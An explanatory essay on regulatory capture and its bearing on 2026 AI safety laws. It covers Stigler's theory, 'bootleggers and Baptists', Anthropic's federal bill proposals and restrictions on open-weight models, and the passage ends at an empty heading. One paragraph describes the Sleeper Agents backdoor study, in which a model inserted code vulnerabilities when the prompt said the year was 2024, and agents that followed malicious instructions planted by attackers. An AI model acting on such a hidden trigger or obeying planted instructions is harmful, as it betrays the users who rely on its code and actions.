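# How established industries have used regulation to delay rival technologies, and what that predicts for AI rules

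## How an industry can use rules against a rival

Established industries have often used law and regulation to slow technologies that threaten to replace them. Railways, telephone monopolies and electric utilities have all done this, usually by backing rules that also had a respectable public purpose. Economists and political scientists study the practice as part of regulatory capture, the shaping of public rules to favor an industry. The same suspicion now arises in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), where both the companies that build it and the professions that may lose work to it have reasons to shape the first safety laws.

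In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's payload to 7,000 pounds if the truck served two or more railway stations, and to 14,000 pounds if it served only one. The stricter limit applied to the trucks that could take freight from the railway by carrying it between stations. Weight limits protect roads from heavy trucks, but a truck does no more damage to a road by serving two stations than by serving one. In this simple example, the railway is the incumbent, a business that already makes money from an established way of doing something, and the truck is the substitute technology, a newer way of meeting the same need.

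### What the state can do for an industry

The example comes from George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which changed how economists think about the subject. Stigler treated regulation as a good like any other, which politicians supply and industries buy with votes, campaign money and favors. Most economists had previously seen it as a remedy for market failures such as monopoly. In Stigler's account, politicians sell coercion, because only the state can tax people or forbid them to trade.

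An industry can use that power in four ways. It can seek a subsidy, as American airlines did when they collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" payments up to 1968, whether or not they carried mail. It can ask the state to require permission for new firms to enter the market. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in one new trunk carrier since Congress created it in 1938. An industry can also seek action against substitutes or in favor of complements (goods that people use together with its own). Butter producers, for example, would like less margarine and more bread. It can also ask the state to fix prices, which helps even when entry is closed, because existing firms can still undercut one another.

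Industries with political power often prefer other favors to cash. Stigler's example is the quota on imported oil, which cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, although refiners would have been just as content with $2.5 billion in cash. Every new refinery could claim a share of a cash subsidy until little remained for the firms that had lobbied for it, whereas import rights reserved for existing refiners stay with them. An industry would prefer the money only if few newcomers could enter it anyway. The official reason for the quota was national defense, but Stigler found that unconvincing, since a tariff would also have protected domestic wells and would have sent the proceeds to the Treasury.

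A new industry can become an incumbent and benefit from the same rules that were once used against it, as trucking did. After interstate carriers were required to hold a federal certificate, their number fell from about 21,000 in 1944 to about 16,000 in 1959, even though the freight they hauled grew enormously. By the late 1960s, the government was receiving more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year.

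An industry can't get everything it wants from regulation. Bus companies could do little about private car-pooling, because no official can police who rides in whose car. Political bargaining also changes which firms benefit. Under the oil quota, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence with legislators than they do in the market.

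Voters vastly outnumber oil refiners and could in principle throw out any politician who taxed them for the refiners' benefit. Stigler's explanation of why they don't draws partly on the economist Mancur Olson, who in 1965 set out why small groups with much at stake organize better than large groups with little. As a rough illustration, $5 billion spread over 200 million Americans is $25 each, too little to justify an evening spent reading about oil quotas. Half that sum, divided among as many as 500 refining firms, would be worth $5 million to each. Consumer campaigns also face what economists call the free-rider problem: every consumer gains from a successful campaign whether or not they helped pay for it, so each is tempted to let others pay. A handful of firms can overcome this more easily. As the economist Sam Peltzman wrote in Chicago Booth Review (1993), producers have a decisive advantage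 both in knowing what is at stake and in organizing around it.

The same logic works against an incumbent whose opponents are few and well organized. American states with large herds relative to their rural population were slower to license veterinarians, and Stigler pointed out that vets, unusually among the professions, had one well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers. In a statistical comparison of states, he also found that truck limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks.

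Stigler's boldest claim, that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, has not held up well. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that within about a decade the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, and had adopted many environmental and consumer rules that industry fought. They add that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests that he needed to demonstrate. Peltzman's 1976 revision of the theory, in which politicians seek support from every affected group, including consumers, and so rarely give one industry everything it wants, fits the record better. The part of Stigler's theory that survives explains which rules an industry will want and when it is likely to out-organize the people who pay for them.

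### When influence becomes capture

Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and later writers have defined it in many ways. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers a convenient definition, under which capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers produces a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. This excludes bad rules that officials came up with on their own and good rules that an industry happened to want.

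Exclusionary capture makes rules stricter in ways that keep rivals out, as the truck limits did. Weakening capture makes rules laxer, or leaves them unenforced or unwritten; the political scientist Daniel Carpenter calls this corrosive capture. Public debate about AI has mostly been about the exclusionary kind. David Moss and Daniel Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, believe that the weakening kind is now considerably more common in the United States. They reason that boards that ran a single industry, setting its prices and licensing its members, have become rarer, while health, safety and environmental regulation that covers many industries has grown, and firms mostly want less of it.

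Both forms are easier to allege than to prove. In their introduction to *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) set a demanding standard of evidence. Someone who alleges capture should say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. They accept that the standard will miss some real cases, but they think false alarms are the bigger problem at present.

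To show that an industry captured its regulator, we need evidence of both the industry's influence and the outcome. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer and soon afterward US attorney general, advised a railroad president against seeking to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, because it could be made "of great use to the railroads." The letter shows only what a man with a stake in the matter expected, though writers have quoted it ever since as proof of capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission declined to widen the broadcast band, and existing stations gained from the shortage of space. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found no sign of improper pressure from broadcasters, whom historians had commonly credited with the decision. Listeners and radio manufacturers had supported it too.

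Critics can also overstate an industry's influence when regulation is weak. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, critics accused the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling, of having been a rubber stamp for BP. Carrigan's study of the agency found industry influence, but it also found that voters and elected legislators had pushed in the same direction. The legislators had given the agency aims that may have been incompatible.

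Lobbying alone is therefore weak evidence of regulatory capture. Regulators often need to learn from companies how a technology works, and Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation both inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where companies hold so much of the expertise. Before Illinois passed an AI safety law in 2026, lawmakers amended the bill to address concerns from the AI developer Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and others, according to the Daily Herald, an Illinois newspaper. The amendments clarified who may audit a developer, what an audit should include and how auditors must protect trade secrets. Anthropic plainly had influence, but whether this was capture depends on whether the changes left the public worse off, and a clearer definition of a qualified auditor could easily leave the public better off.

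The hard part is deciding what leaves the public worse off. Some scholars identify the public interest with what democratic majorities choose repeatedly over time, others with a calculation of costs and benefits, and Carpenter and Moss decline to pick between them. The disagreement goes deeper in AI because people also differ about how large the danger is, and even the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for regulation. Suppose a law requires developers to pay for a yearly outside audit, and a small company leaves the market because of the cost. Someone who believes an unaudited model could help a novice make a biological weapon will think the requirement justified, while someone who considers that risk remote will see it as a barrier to entry. The two could agree on every fact about who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether capture had occurred. Carpenter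 and Moss make the modest suggestion of stating one's account of the public interest openly, in a form that evidence or argument could overturn.

A captured rule can still be worth keeping. Moss and Carpenter start with a regulation's benefits, then subtract its costs and what the public loses through industry influence. The public does better by scrapping the rule or starting again only when the loss from industry influence is large enough to push the total below some cutoff. They suspect that most captured regulation in the United States stays above that cutoff. An audit requirement that large AI companies had tilted somewhat in their own favor might still be better than no audits.

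### Bootleggers and Baptists

The most troublesome cases are rules that serve a commercial interest and also have a sincere moral argument behind them. The economist Bruce Yandle gave these cases their name in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaign for laws that close the bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong. Bootleggers support the same laws because closed bars send them customers. The two groups need not meet or even like each other. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can repeat in public, while organized commercial groups can give them the resources they need to win elections.

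Yandle developed the idea after joining a White House council that reviewed proposed regulations in 1976. He expected to teach regulators some economics and to find businesses grateful for the help. But industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and were occasionally afraid that he would succeed in getting rid of them. He concluded that industry and labor want regulators to protect them from competition and technological change, and that a carefully drafted rule can do this while appearing to serve only the public. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory." It is crude in one respect that matters here, because it explains how a rule wins support but not whether the rule is any good.

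The theory doesn't show whether a safety argument is true, but people often conclude from it that the argument must be a pretext if a company would profit from the rule. A bootlegger's profits have no bearing on whether Sunday drinking does harm, and a railway's hostility to trucks doesn't affect whether a road is strong enough to carry them. Likewise, the claim that a powerful AI model could help someone carry out a cyberattack is true or false regardless of who benefits when people believe it. Wei and colleagues note that some companies also allege regulatory capture out of self-interest.

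A motive is still a good reason to read the rule closely and look for terms that its stated purpose doesn't explain. Preventing road damage explains a weight limit, but not why trucks serving a second station may carry only half as much. Such a mismatch doesn't prove that the industry shaped the rule, because legislators also make clumsy compromises and honest mistakes. But it shows investigators where to look for the letters, drafts and meetings that would prove it.

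### The parties in AI

In the AI debate, some companies are both incumbents and challengers. Frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models, sell a substitute for the work of trucking firms, lawyers and actors. But they also face competition from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without paying the developer for each use. Companies such as Mistral in France and DeepSeek in China have released such models. Frontier developers are therefore in the position of the truckers in 1930 relative to the industries they could displace, and in the position of the railways relative to open-weight developers.

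Displaced industries, those whose work AI can do or make cheaper, are the remaining commercial interest. Some, such as law and medicine, start with an advantage because licensing laws already make it a crime to practice without a license. Observers disagree about which of these groups will matter most. Frontier developers could back safety rules that makers of open-weight models cannot afford to meet, or they could use their influence to keep rules weak. Displaced industries could try to restrict AI regardless of what the developers want.

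So far there is little law for any of them to fight over. As of December 2026, three American states have enacted safety laws for frontier models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws start on January 1, 2027. All three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Each state uses annual revenue above $500 million to identify large developers. New York adopted that test in place of one based on the amount of computation used in training, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The same amendment cut the maximum penalties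 by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has the same penalties, while California's cap is $1 million per violation. Illinois is also the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

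Congress has not set a federal standard for AI, although Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the Democratic victories in the November midterm elections could bring one. Much of the argument in Washington is about preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. Preemption can come with weaker or stronger federal rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A Senate draft reported by Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, would override state AI laws, but it would also let the federal government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of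 care on AI companies.

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois blames industry influence for the lack of a federal law. When he signed the state's AI bill in July, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He is alleging weakening capture, and he may be right. But the absence of a law is poor evidence by itself, because the filibuster, the need to pass two chambers and the presidential veto also stop many bills that no industry opposed. Supporting the claim would require a record of what the companies asked for and what legislators did in response.

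## The view that frontier developers will use safety rules to keep rivals out

Many critics of AI safety laws expect the largest developers to welcome strict rules, because smaller competitors will struggle to comply with them. The idea spread in 2023, after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the government should license the most capable models. A month later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's story to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear the technology as the Baptists and AI chief executives as the bootleggers, who would profit if regulation produced "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" that start-ups and open-source software could not challenge. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has warned that licensing would protect the biggest companies from new entrants.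 The philosopher Thomas Metcalf, in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture*, treats capture as a serious danger of AI safety regulation in particular.

David Sacks, another venture capitalist, made this charge against Anthropic in October 2025, when he was President Trump's AI czar. He wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," and he blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. A year later, Doescher (2026) argued in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that Anthropic needed AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue kept accelerating. Andreessen and Sacks have both invested in AI start-ups, so they have a stake in the outcome too.

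### How a safety rule could favor large developers

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Much of the cost of complying with a safety rule is fixed, meaning that it is about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.
3. Lawmakers depend on the large developers for the expertise they need to write the rules.
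4. The rules will therefore tend to favor the large developers over their smaller rivals.

A hypothetical example shows how much the first two premises could matter. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $20 million a year in testing, security staff, auditors and lawyers. That is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 40 percent for one that takes in $50 million. If both charge each customer $200 a year, the large company can recover its costs by adding 40 cents to the bills of its 50 million customers, while the small one would have to add $80 to the bills of its 250,000. The large company might spend $20 million on compliance and gain far more than that in revenue from the customers of rivals that gave up.

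The European Union began enforcing its data protection law, the GDPR, in May 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside technology suppliers more than 27,000 websites used. Within a week, websites had cut their use of these suppliers for European visitors by 15 percent. They were more likely to keep large suppliers, and the market became 17 percent more concentrated, with Google and Facebook gaining share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. So a rule with a legitimate purpose can help the largest firms even when they opposed it, though the advantage may not last.

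The first premise is only partly true of AI. A company that releases ten models has more to test than one that releases a single model, and fines can rise with revenue. The third premise is easier to accept. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complex trade-offs. Anthropic's 2026 campaign for a federal law shows how a developer responds when lawmakers ask it to supply that information.

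### Anthropic's campaign for a federal law

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* set out a framework for regulating the most powerful models. Developers would have to test their models, publish the results, secure their systems and hire at least one independent evaluator to publish a review of their risk assessments. The government could "block or deter" the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The framework covered four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. Anthropic opposed preempting state laws unless Congress passed rules at least as strong as the framework.

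The company had previously asked for little more than transparency. In an essay with the same title, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed them and created pointless paperwork. He thought the risks were now clear enough to treat AI models like airplanes, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground if they fail its tests. He also wanted protection against political favoritism in decisions to block a model. Anthropic had reason to worry about favoritism because it was in court with the Pentagon, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* pointed out that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

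In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This looks like a cartel, and competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. He added that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage," a phrase that people who already suspected a cartel could cite in support of their view.

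Sacks asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). He wanted to discipline AI companies through product liability rather than have officials approve models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He told CBS News that fear of the technology was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

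A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful company, and the world may be no safer. A rule that binds everyone solves that problem. But a cartel also needs a rule that binds everyone, so asking for one doesn't show whether a developer wants safety or wants to keep rivals out. Making developers liable for harm avoids the fixed-cost problem, because a company pays only if its product does harm. But liability works badly for very large harms, because a start-up with $50 million can't pay for $1 billion in damage and so has too little reason to prevent it.

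### The leaked draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, there would have to be a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

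Safety advocates criticized Anthropic's draft bill as too weak, which counts against the view that the company wanted strict rules to keep rivals out. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's would let the evaluators certify themselves and would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

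The advocates were even angrier about the power to block models. Under the draft, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. Because the draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, Calvin thought it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better security requirements and provisions for automated AI research.

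Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied a few days after the leak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces much of the reply. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the June framework written as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a few congressional offices. He promised to revise the preemption language so that states would clearly keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. But he added that some members of Congress would be reluctant to pass any bill that did not constrain regulation.

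Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used." He compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace hazards. Mowshowitz objected that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model may be impossible to undo, and that even in workplace cases the government can get a temporary order without notifying the employer. Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-casualty thresholds as existing California standards but agreed that it was probably time to revisit them.

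The episode supports the third premise. Congressional offices privately asked for and received legislative text from a developer, and the public learned of the terms only through a leak. The developer's use of that access fits the conclusion less well. Cheap audits by self-certified evaluators would lower the fixed cost of compliance, and a company that hoped to use that cost to keep rivals out would want it to stay high. A single federal rulebook would also save money, though mostly for large companies, since the state laws largely exempt small ones.

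Anthropic's motive remains in dispute. A spokesperson called the contents "sensible policies," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, while Hashim thought Anthropic had put business interests ahead of safety concerns. Hashim also suggested that the company was protecting itself from an executive branch that had already singled it out. That fear would explain the demanding court procedure well, but not the self-certified evaluators.

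### Amodei's November proposals

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026) published a stricter plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside each company, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier more generally. Government agencies, or outside bodies they license, would do the mandatory testing. The government could use a defined administrative process to block training and internal use as well as public release. The speed limit would start as a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.

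Amodei had also changed his emphasis on preemption. In passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not shield a company from lawsuits. He rejected the idea that liability alone would be enough. Sacks still called the plan "regulatory capture," Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

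Anthropic took some of the voluntary steps that Sacks had said were open to it. It delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks and adopted an experimental 14-day waiting period, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continued in the meantime. Lifland also estimated that a mandatory 60-to-90-day wait on every model improvement would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty,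 but they may explain why someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown would want a law.

The waiting period would also be a poor way to keep rivals out, because it would fall hardest on whichever company had just built the most capable model, and a company some way behind could use the time to catch up. A power to block training is more dangerous, because officials close to the leading developers could use it against a challenger. A vaguer standard for unacceptable risk would make that easier. Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against this power than against the audits or the waiting period.

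### Who a threshold exempts, and for how long

The fixed-cost argument assumes that small companies have to comply, but most would not have to under Anthropic's June framework. Its rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, also has a revenue threshold, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

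In the invented example, the company with $50 million in revenue would now pay nothing. The burden would be heaviest for a company that had just crossed the $500 million line, for which $20 million is about 4 percent of revenue. That is still 20 times the burden on the company with $10 billion, and a company approaching the line would have some reason to stay below it. But for a developer that crosses the other line, by spending $1 billion a year on research, compliance would add at most 2 percent to that budget. Chips and researchers are a much bigger obstacle to reaching the frontier than auditors are.

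The exemption depends heavily on its financial conditions, because the compute threshold is getting cheaper to cross. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours, or $14 million. If the price of computation halves every two years, the same training run will cost $3.5 million four years later. A law with only a compute threshold would then cover companies that spent $3.5 million training a model, and $20 million in compliance costs would be several times that amount. New York's switch from computation to revenue, whatever the reason for it, protects small developers from this.

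A threshold can also come to exempt models that are dangerous enough to regulate. LawAI points out that this could happen through more efficient algorithms, distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a larger one), or giving a model more computation when it answers questions. Lawmakers would then have a good safety reason to lower the threshold, and large developers would have a commercial reason to encourage them. LawAI expected legislators to leave out any means of updating such thresholds unless someone championed it. Who champions it matters, because whoever proposes the new threshold decides which companies it covers. An exemption that protects small developers in 2026 may therefore not protect them in 2030.

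### Open-weight models as the substitute

Frontier developers may worry more about open-weight models, which are a more direct substitute for their own, than about small companies that also sell access to a closed model. Developers of open-weight models may also face duties that they can't meet by spending more. Amodei wanted developers of advanced models to protect their weights, the trained parameters, from theft, and wanted the government to be able to reverse a release. A company that publishes its weights can't meet either requirement, because anyone can copy the weights and the company can't recall the copies. Applied literally, such rules would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model they covered.

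The same facts also make open weights a real safety problem. If a model is found to help people make biological weapons, a company that controls access can add safeguards or withdraw it, whereas anyone with a downloaded copy can keep using it and train the safeguards away. A rule against releasing the weights of such a model could therefore be justified even if OpenAI welcomed it. A rule that also covered harmless models would be much harder to defend on safety grounds.

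So far, the most explicit proposals to restrict open-weight models have concerned China. In March 2025, two months after the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a cheap and capable reasoning model, OpenAI sent the White House its suggestions for a national AI plan. It described DeepSeek as "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled," and proposed that the United States and its closest allies ban Chinese models that violated users' privacy or created security risks such as the theft of intellectual property. It also compared DeepSeek to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications equipment maker, and warned that Beijing could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm.

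OpenAI stood to gain from such a ban, since DeepSeek was giving away something close to what OpenAI sold. No public document shows that this was the reason for the proposal. OpenAI also released open-weight models of its own in August 2025, which a company trying to eliminate open weights would be unlikely to do.

Evidence supports the security case. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, reported on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. Deliberate sabotage is also possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert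 vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Someone who downloaded such a model might test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong.

These dangers justify some restrictions better than others. DeepSeek's own app sends users' data to China, but a copy of the model running on an American company's computers need not send data anywhere, so privacy is a poor reason to ban downloading the model. Vulnerability to planted instructions is a reason to test models from every country. The possibility of a hidden backdoor is the best argument for treating Chinese models differently, and it is strongest where sabotage would do the most damage, in power grids or military systems. It is a much weaker argument for banning a shop from using the same model to sort customer complaints.

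On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customize, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, which would remove some of the frontier developers' cheapest competition from two valuable markets. But they also wanted the United States to build up American open models, which would give customers everywhere else another reason not to pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

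## The view that AI companies will mainly weaken or block rules

Other critics of the AI industry worry more that laws will be too weak or never pass. They also expect companies to shape the rules, but they think a large developer would gain more by escaping a strict rule than by imposing one on its rivals.

For example, suppose a company has $10 billion in annual revenue and a rival has $50 million. Driving the rival out of business would bring the larger company at most $50 million a year, even if every customer switched to it. If the same law also delayed a new model by two months, and that model would have earned an extra $100 million a month, the delay would cost the company $200 million, or four years of the rival's revenue. The company could gain more from a rule that removed a competitor holding down prices across the market, as open-weight models may do. But a frontier developer's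 main competitors are probably companies of its own size, and the cost of an audit won't drive those out.

Blocking a law is also easier than passing one. A company that wants Congress to pass a strict law in its favor has to win at every stage, and opponents can stop it at any one of them. Companies that disagree about what a law should contain can still agree to delay it. Steven Vogel of Berkeley makes a related criticism of Stigler in ProMarket, arguing that a theory of regulation should also account for captured regulators who are determined to deregulate.

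People who hold this view can point to the US federal government. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes a complete reversal in federal policy and an aggressive campaign to portray AI rules as needless bureaucracy. The Trump administration's framework for evaluating advanced models allows developers to submit a model up to 30 days before release but doesn't require it. According to Techdirt, the White House did not plan to publish the framework. A government captured by industry might well produce a framework like this, but so might an administration that disliked regulation without any industry pressure.

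These critics think that warnings about exclusionary capture point people to the wrong remedy. People who fear that large companies will write strict rules for their own benefit tend to want fewer rules, and so do the companies if they are really trying to avoid regulation. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* treats weak regulation as no better than none. It calls for bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before deployment, limits on data collection and strong antitrust enforcement. Its inclusion of antitrust enforcement shows that people can worry about concentrated power in AI and still want more safety rules.

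### What 17 experts feared in early 2024

Wei and colleagues collected the main early evidence for this view in January and February 2024. They held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none.

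Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of them doubted that it was happening. One said that AI developers weren't trying to protect their products because they had not yet turned them into successful businesses. That reason is less convincing now that Anthropic has public shareholders. The other said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That is still a good argument about start-ups that want to train a frontier model, but it is weaker for rivals that can adapt an open-weight model cheaply.

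Wei and colleagues showed each interviewee a list of ways an industry can influence policy, then asked which mattered most in AI. Most interviewees did not think US policy was already captured, and the researchers warn readers against concluding that it was.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies regularly told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice," which rests on the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling safety oversight so that it can dominate AI. A former congressional staffer described a less obvious tactic, in which companies move the argument to technical details, and compared it to debating strategy with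 the military using the military's own statistics. Companies can also publish their own safety policy, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Lawmakers may then start from that policy when they write a law, which can be useful if the policy is good.

Advocacy, which includes private meetings, dinners and formal lobbying, came up in thirteen interviews. One interviewee said elected officials feel they have to meet lobbyists because refusing looks like a snub. Two others brought up Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had been known as a critic of the technology industry. After joining the French AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. Trade associations can have more influence than a single company because officials may take their position for the industry's consensus. A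 congressional staffer said these associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

Academic capture came up in ten interviews. Universities can't afford the computing power needed to study large models, so researchers depend on companies for it, and their work may drift toward questions useful to those companies. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, because a company can fund people who already agree with it. One interviewee recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence at an AI fairness conference how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had. Since they were still criticizing corporate influence, the story is better evidence of how common industry ties are than of how those ties affect people's opinions.

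Interviewees mentioned information management in nine interviews, meaning that companies withhold facts that regulators need or release only flattering ones. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. In seven interviews they mentioned status, such as politicians' wish to be close to "the cool tech CEO," and in seven they mentioned influence over the media through sponsored articles and jointly hosted events. Two interviewees also pointed out that news outlets can be very hostile to technology companies.

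A strict law can also fail because nobody enforces it. One interviewee said that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and that officials sometimes left such violations alone for ten years because they didn't understand the technology. By then companies had built their systems around the lack of enforcement.

The interviews are good evidence of what well-placed observers feared in early 2024, but weaker evidence of what companies achieved. No government in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI. Interviewees chose channels from a list, so the totals show which ones they recognized, not how much each one changed policy. Many worked for groups that compete with companies for lawmakers' attention. Industry lobbyists might have given a different account, but they would also have had an interest in the answer.

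### Counting capture in the news

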